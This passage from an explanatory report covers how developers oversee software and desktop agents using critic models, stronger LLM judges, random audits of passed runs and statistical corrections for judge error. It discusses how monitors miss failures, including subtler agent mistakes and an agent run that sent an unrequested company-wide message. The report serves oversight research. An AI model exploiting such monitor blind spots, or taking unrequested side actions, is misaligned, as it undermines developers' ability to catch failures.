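| Runs people read | 2,480 | 1,598 |
| Share of those that failed | 52% | 8% |
| Failures that pass unread | 720 | 72 |
| Reading time at half an hour per run | 1,240 hours | 799 hours |
| Reading time per failure found | 1 hour | 6 hours |

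The critic saves work. With it, people find 1,280 failures by reading 2,480 of the weaker agent's runs, while the same number of runs chosen at random would contain about 496. The better agent fails a tenth as often, but people still read almost two thirds as many runs because nearly all the flags are false alarms. Reading eleven or twelve good runs in a row could also make a reviewer less careful with the next one.

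A stronger judge can read the flagged runs before people do. On the harder *AgentHorizon* recordings, GPT-5.5 rejected 90% of failures and accepted 72% of successes. If it did equally well on the 1,598 runs flagged for the better agent, it would send about 530 of them to people, including 115 failures. This would cost about 645 dollars and save more than 500 hours of reading, but it would miss 13 of the failures the critic had caught. The true result would probably be worse, since a run that misleads one model often misleads another, and these rates come from desktop work rather than code. The stronger judge also can't recover the 72 failures the critic accepted, because it reads only the flagged runs.

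Some runs may deserve human review whatever their score. In one *AgentHorizon* case, the recording showed the requested project update but also an unrequested message to a company-wide channel, and Claude Opus 4.7 accepted the run. GPT-5.5 recognized harmful side effects in only 24% of cases, and no other judge exceeded 13%. A developer could use a simple rule to send a run to a person whenever the agent publishes something, spends money or deletes data. People would have more runs to review, but the extra runs would be those in which a missed failure does the most damage.

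### Recovering the failure rate from the flag rate

The share of runs that a critic flags is not the share that failed. In the example, the critic flags 24.8% of runs when 20% fail, and 16% when 2% fail. If the developer knows the critic's error rates, simple algebra recovers the true failure rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from the fact that flags come from both failures and successes:

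flag rate = failure rate × catch rate + (1 − failure rate) × false alarm rate

Solving for the failure rate gives the form that appears in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026):

failure rate = (flag rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

With 2,480 flags this is (0.248 − 0.15) / (0.64 − 0.15) = 0.20, as it should be. With 1,598 flags, it is 0.02.

The correction is very sensitive to mistakes in the critic's error rates, especially when failures are rare. Suppose the better agent still fails 2% of the time, but the critic's false alarm rate is actually 17%, not the 15% used in the formula. The critic then flags 1,794 runs, and the formula gives a failure rate of 6%, three times the true rate. If the false alarm rate is actually 13%, the formula gives −2%.

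Hu and Chong's test data show how large these mistakes can be. The table below shows the flag rate in each of the three task collections, corrected using the final critic's error rates over the whole test set. The last column is the share of runs that failed their tests.

| Task collection | Runs flagged | Corrected failure rate | Actual failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 39% | 49% | 32% |
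| SWE-rebench | 40% | 51% | 35% |
| SWE-smith | 26% | 22% | 34% |

The corrected figure is further from the truth than the uncorrected flag rate in all three collections. The critic wrongly flagged 33% of successes in R2E-Gym, 21% in SWE-rebench and 8% in SWE-smith, so the overall rate of 15% did not match any of them. The formula then divides by 0.49, which roughly doubles any discrepancy. The same agent produced all the runs, so a developer who used error rates measured on another agent could get an even less accurate figure.

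Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied this problem with judges that marked exam answers. He recommends checking Youden's J, which is the catch rate minus the false alarm rate, separately for each model. One judge's J was 0.09 on Gemma's biology answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. When the correction uses one set of error rates for both models, it can reverse the comparison and favour the worse model with high confidence, as it did in one of his tests.

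Measuring a critic's error rates afresh takes human labels, which could instead be used to estimate the failure rate directly. Suppose people label 100 failures and 100 successes to measure the critic's error rates, and the corrected estimate of the failure rate is 20%. The variance formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a margin of error of 12 points. If people instead labelled 200 random runs and ignored the critic, an estimate of 20% would have a margin of 5.5 points. With the error rates of SWE-Critix, direct labelling is more precise at any failure rate.

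Lee and colleagues calculate that, for a judge equally accurate on successes and failures, measuring its errors can be the better use of labels only if it is right on more than about 85% of each. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two answers, was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark. Small critics for agents may well be accurate enough on easy tasks, but SWE-Critix, at 64% and 85%, is not yet close.

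### Random audits of passed runs

Reviewers who read only flagged runs can't tell how many failures the critic misses. For the weaker agent, they would find 1,280 failures but wouldn't know about the other 720. To estimate how many were missed, people also have to read a random sample of the runs that passed. If they chose runs that looked suspicious instead, they would miss the failures that look like successes to both people and the critic.

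In the example, the critic passes 7,520 of the weaker agent's runs, and 9.6% of those are failures. An audit of 200 of them would find about 19 failures, which puts the share between roughly 5% and 14%. Adding the estimated number of missed failures to the 1,280 failures that people found among the flagged runs gives an estimate of the total, without assuming anything about the critic's error rates. The total also shows what share of failures the critic catches.

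Audits are less informative when failures are rare. Only 0.9% of the better agent's passed runs are failures, so an audit of 200 would find one or two on average and none about 18% of the time. Even if people read 300 passed runs and found no failures, they could be 95% confident only that the failure rate was below 1%, which still allows for up to 84 failures among 8,402 passed runs. A developer for whom a single missed failure would be very damaging can't rely on an audit of this size.

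Prediction-powered inference is a way to get more out of a small number of human labels. People label a random sample from all the runs, flagged or not, and the critic grades every run. Fiedler gives the estimate in a form equivalent to

failure rate = H + λ · (C_all − C_sample)

Suppose people read a sample of 400 of the 10,000 runs and find 88 failures, so the failure rate in the sample (H) is 22%. The critic flags 27% of the sample (C_sample) but only 24.8% of all runs (C_all). The sample therefore seems to contain a slightly higher share of bad runs than the full set, and the estimated failure rate for all runs should be below 22%.

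λ controls how much weight the critic's verdicts get. With a λ of 1, the original version of the method, the estimate is 19.8%. But this critic makes so many errors that, on average, a λ of 1 would give a less precise answer than ignoring the critic. The λ that minimises the variance is about 0.42 for this critic, which gives 21.1%. With that setting, 400 human labels are worth about 500.

With a better critic, one that caught 90% of failures and wrongly flagged 5% of successes, the 400 labels would measure the failure rate about as precisely as 1,100 labels without a critic. For the agent that fails 2% of the time, the original critic would make 400 labels equivalent to only about 415. Small critics can thus be useful for finding failures even when they contribute little to measuring how common failures are.

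Lee and colleagues warn that prediction-powered inference gives biased results if the human-labelled runs have a different failure rate from the runs under study. The Rogan–Gladen correction avoids this bias if the critic's error rates stay the same. In Fiedler's tests, however, the error rates changed between models, and prediction-powered inference with fresh labels for each model was more reliable. For a developer overseeing agents, changes in the error rates are harder to avoid. The developer can account for changes in the failure rate by drawing a new random sample from each month's runs, but cannot keep the critic's error rates constant.

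### Error rates after a change of agent

A critic's error rates can change when it grades a new agent, even if it recognises each kind of mistake as well as before, because agents make different mixes of mistakes. Ma and colleagues ran five models through puzzles modelled on an escape room. DeepSeek-R1 always chose a valid next puzzle but got only 46% of its clue-reading steps right. GPT-5.4 chose a valid puzzle 66% of the time and got 98% of its clue-reading steps right. A critic that is good at spotting bad plans but poor at spotting misread clues would catch a much larger share of GPT-5.4's failures than of DeepSeek-R1's.

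Ma and colleagues built the puzzles from small tasks with known answers, so a program can label every step. A developer could run a new agent on such tasks and get a first estimate of the critic's error rates before anyone reads a real run. The puzzles are quite unlike most office or programming work, so the estimate can supplement human audits but not replace them.

An audit can reveal a change in the critic's error rates. Suppose the developer replaces the agent that fails 20% of the time with one that fails 10% of the time but makes subtler mistakes, so the critic catches only 40% of them instead of 64%. Flags fall from 2,480 to 1,750. Using the old error rates, the developer would calculate a failure rate of 5%, half the true rate. The developer would then expect about 9 failures in an audit of 400 passed runs, but would find about 29.
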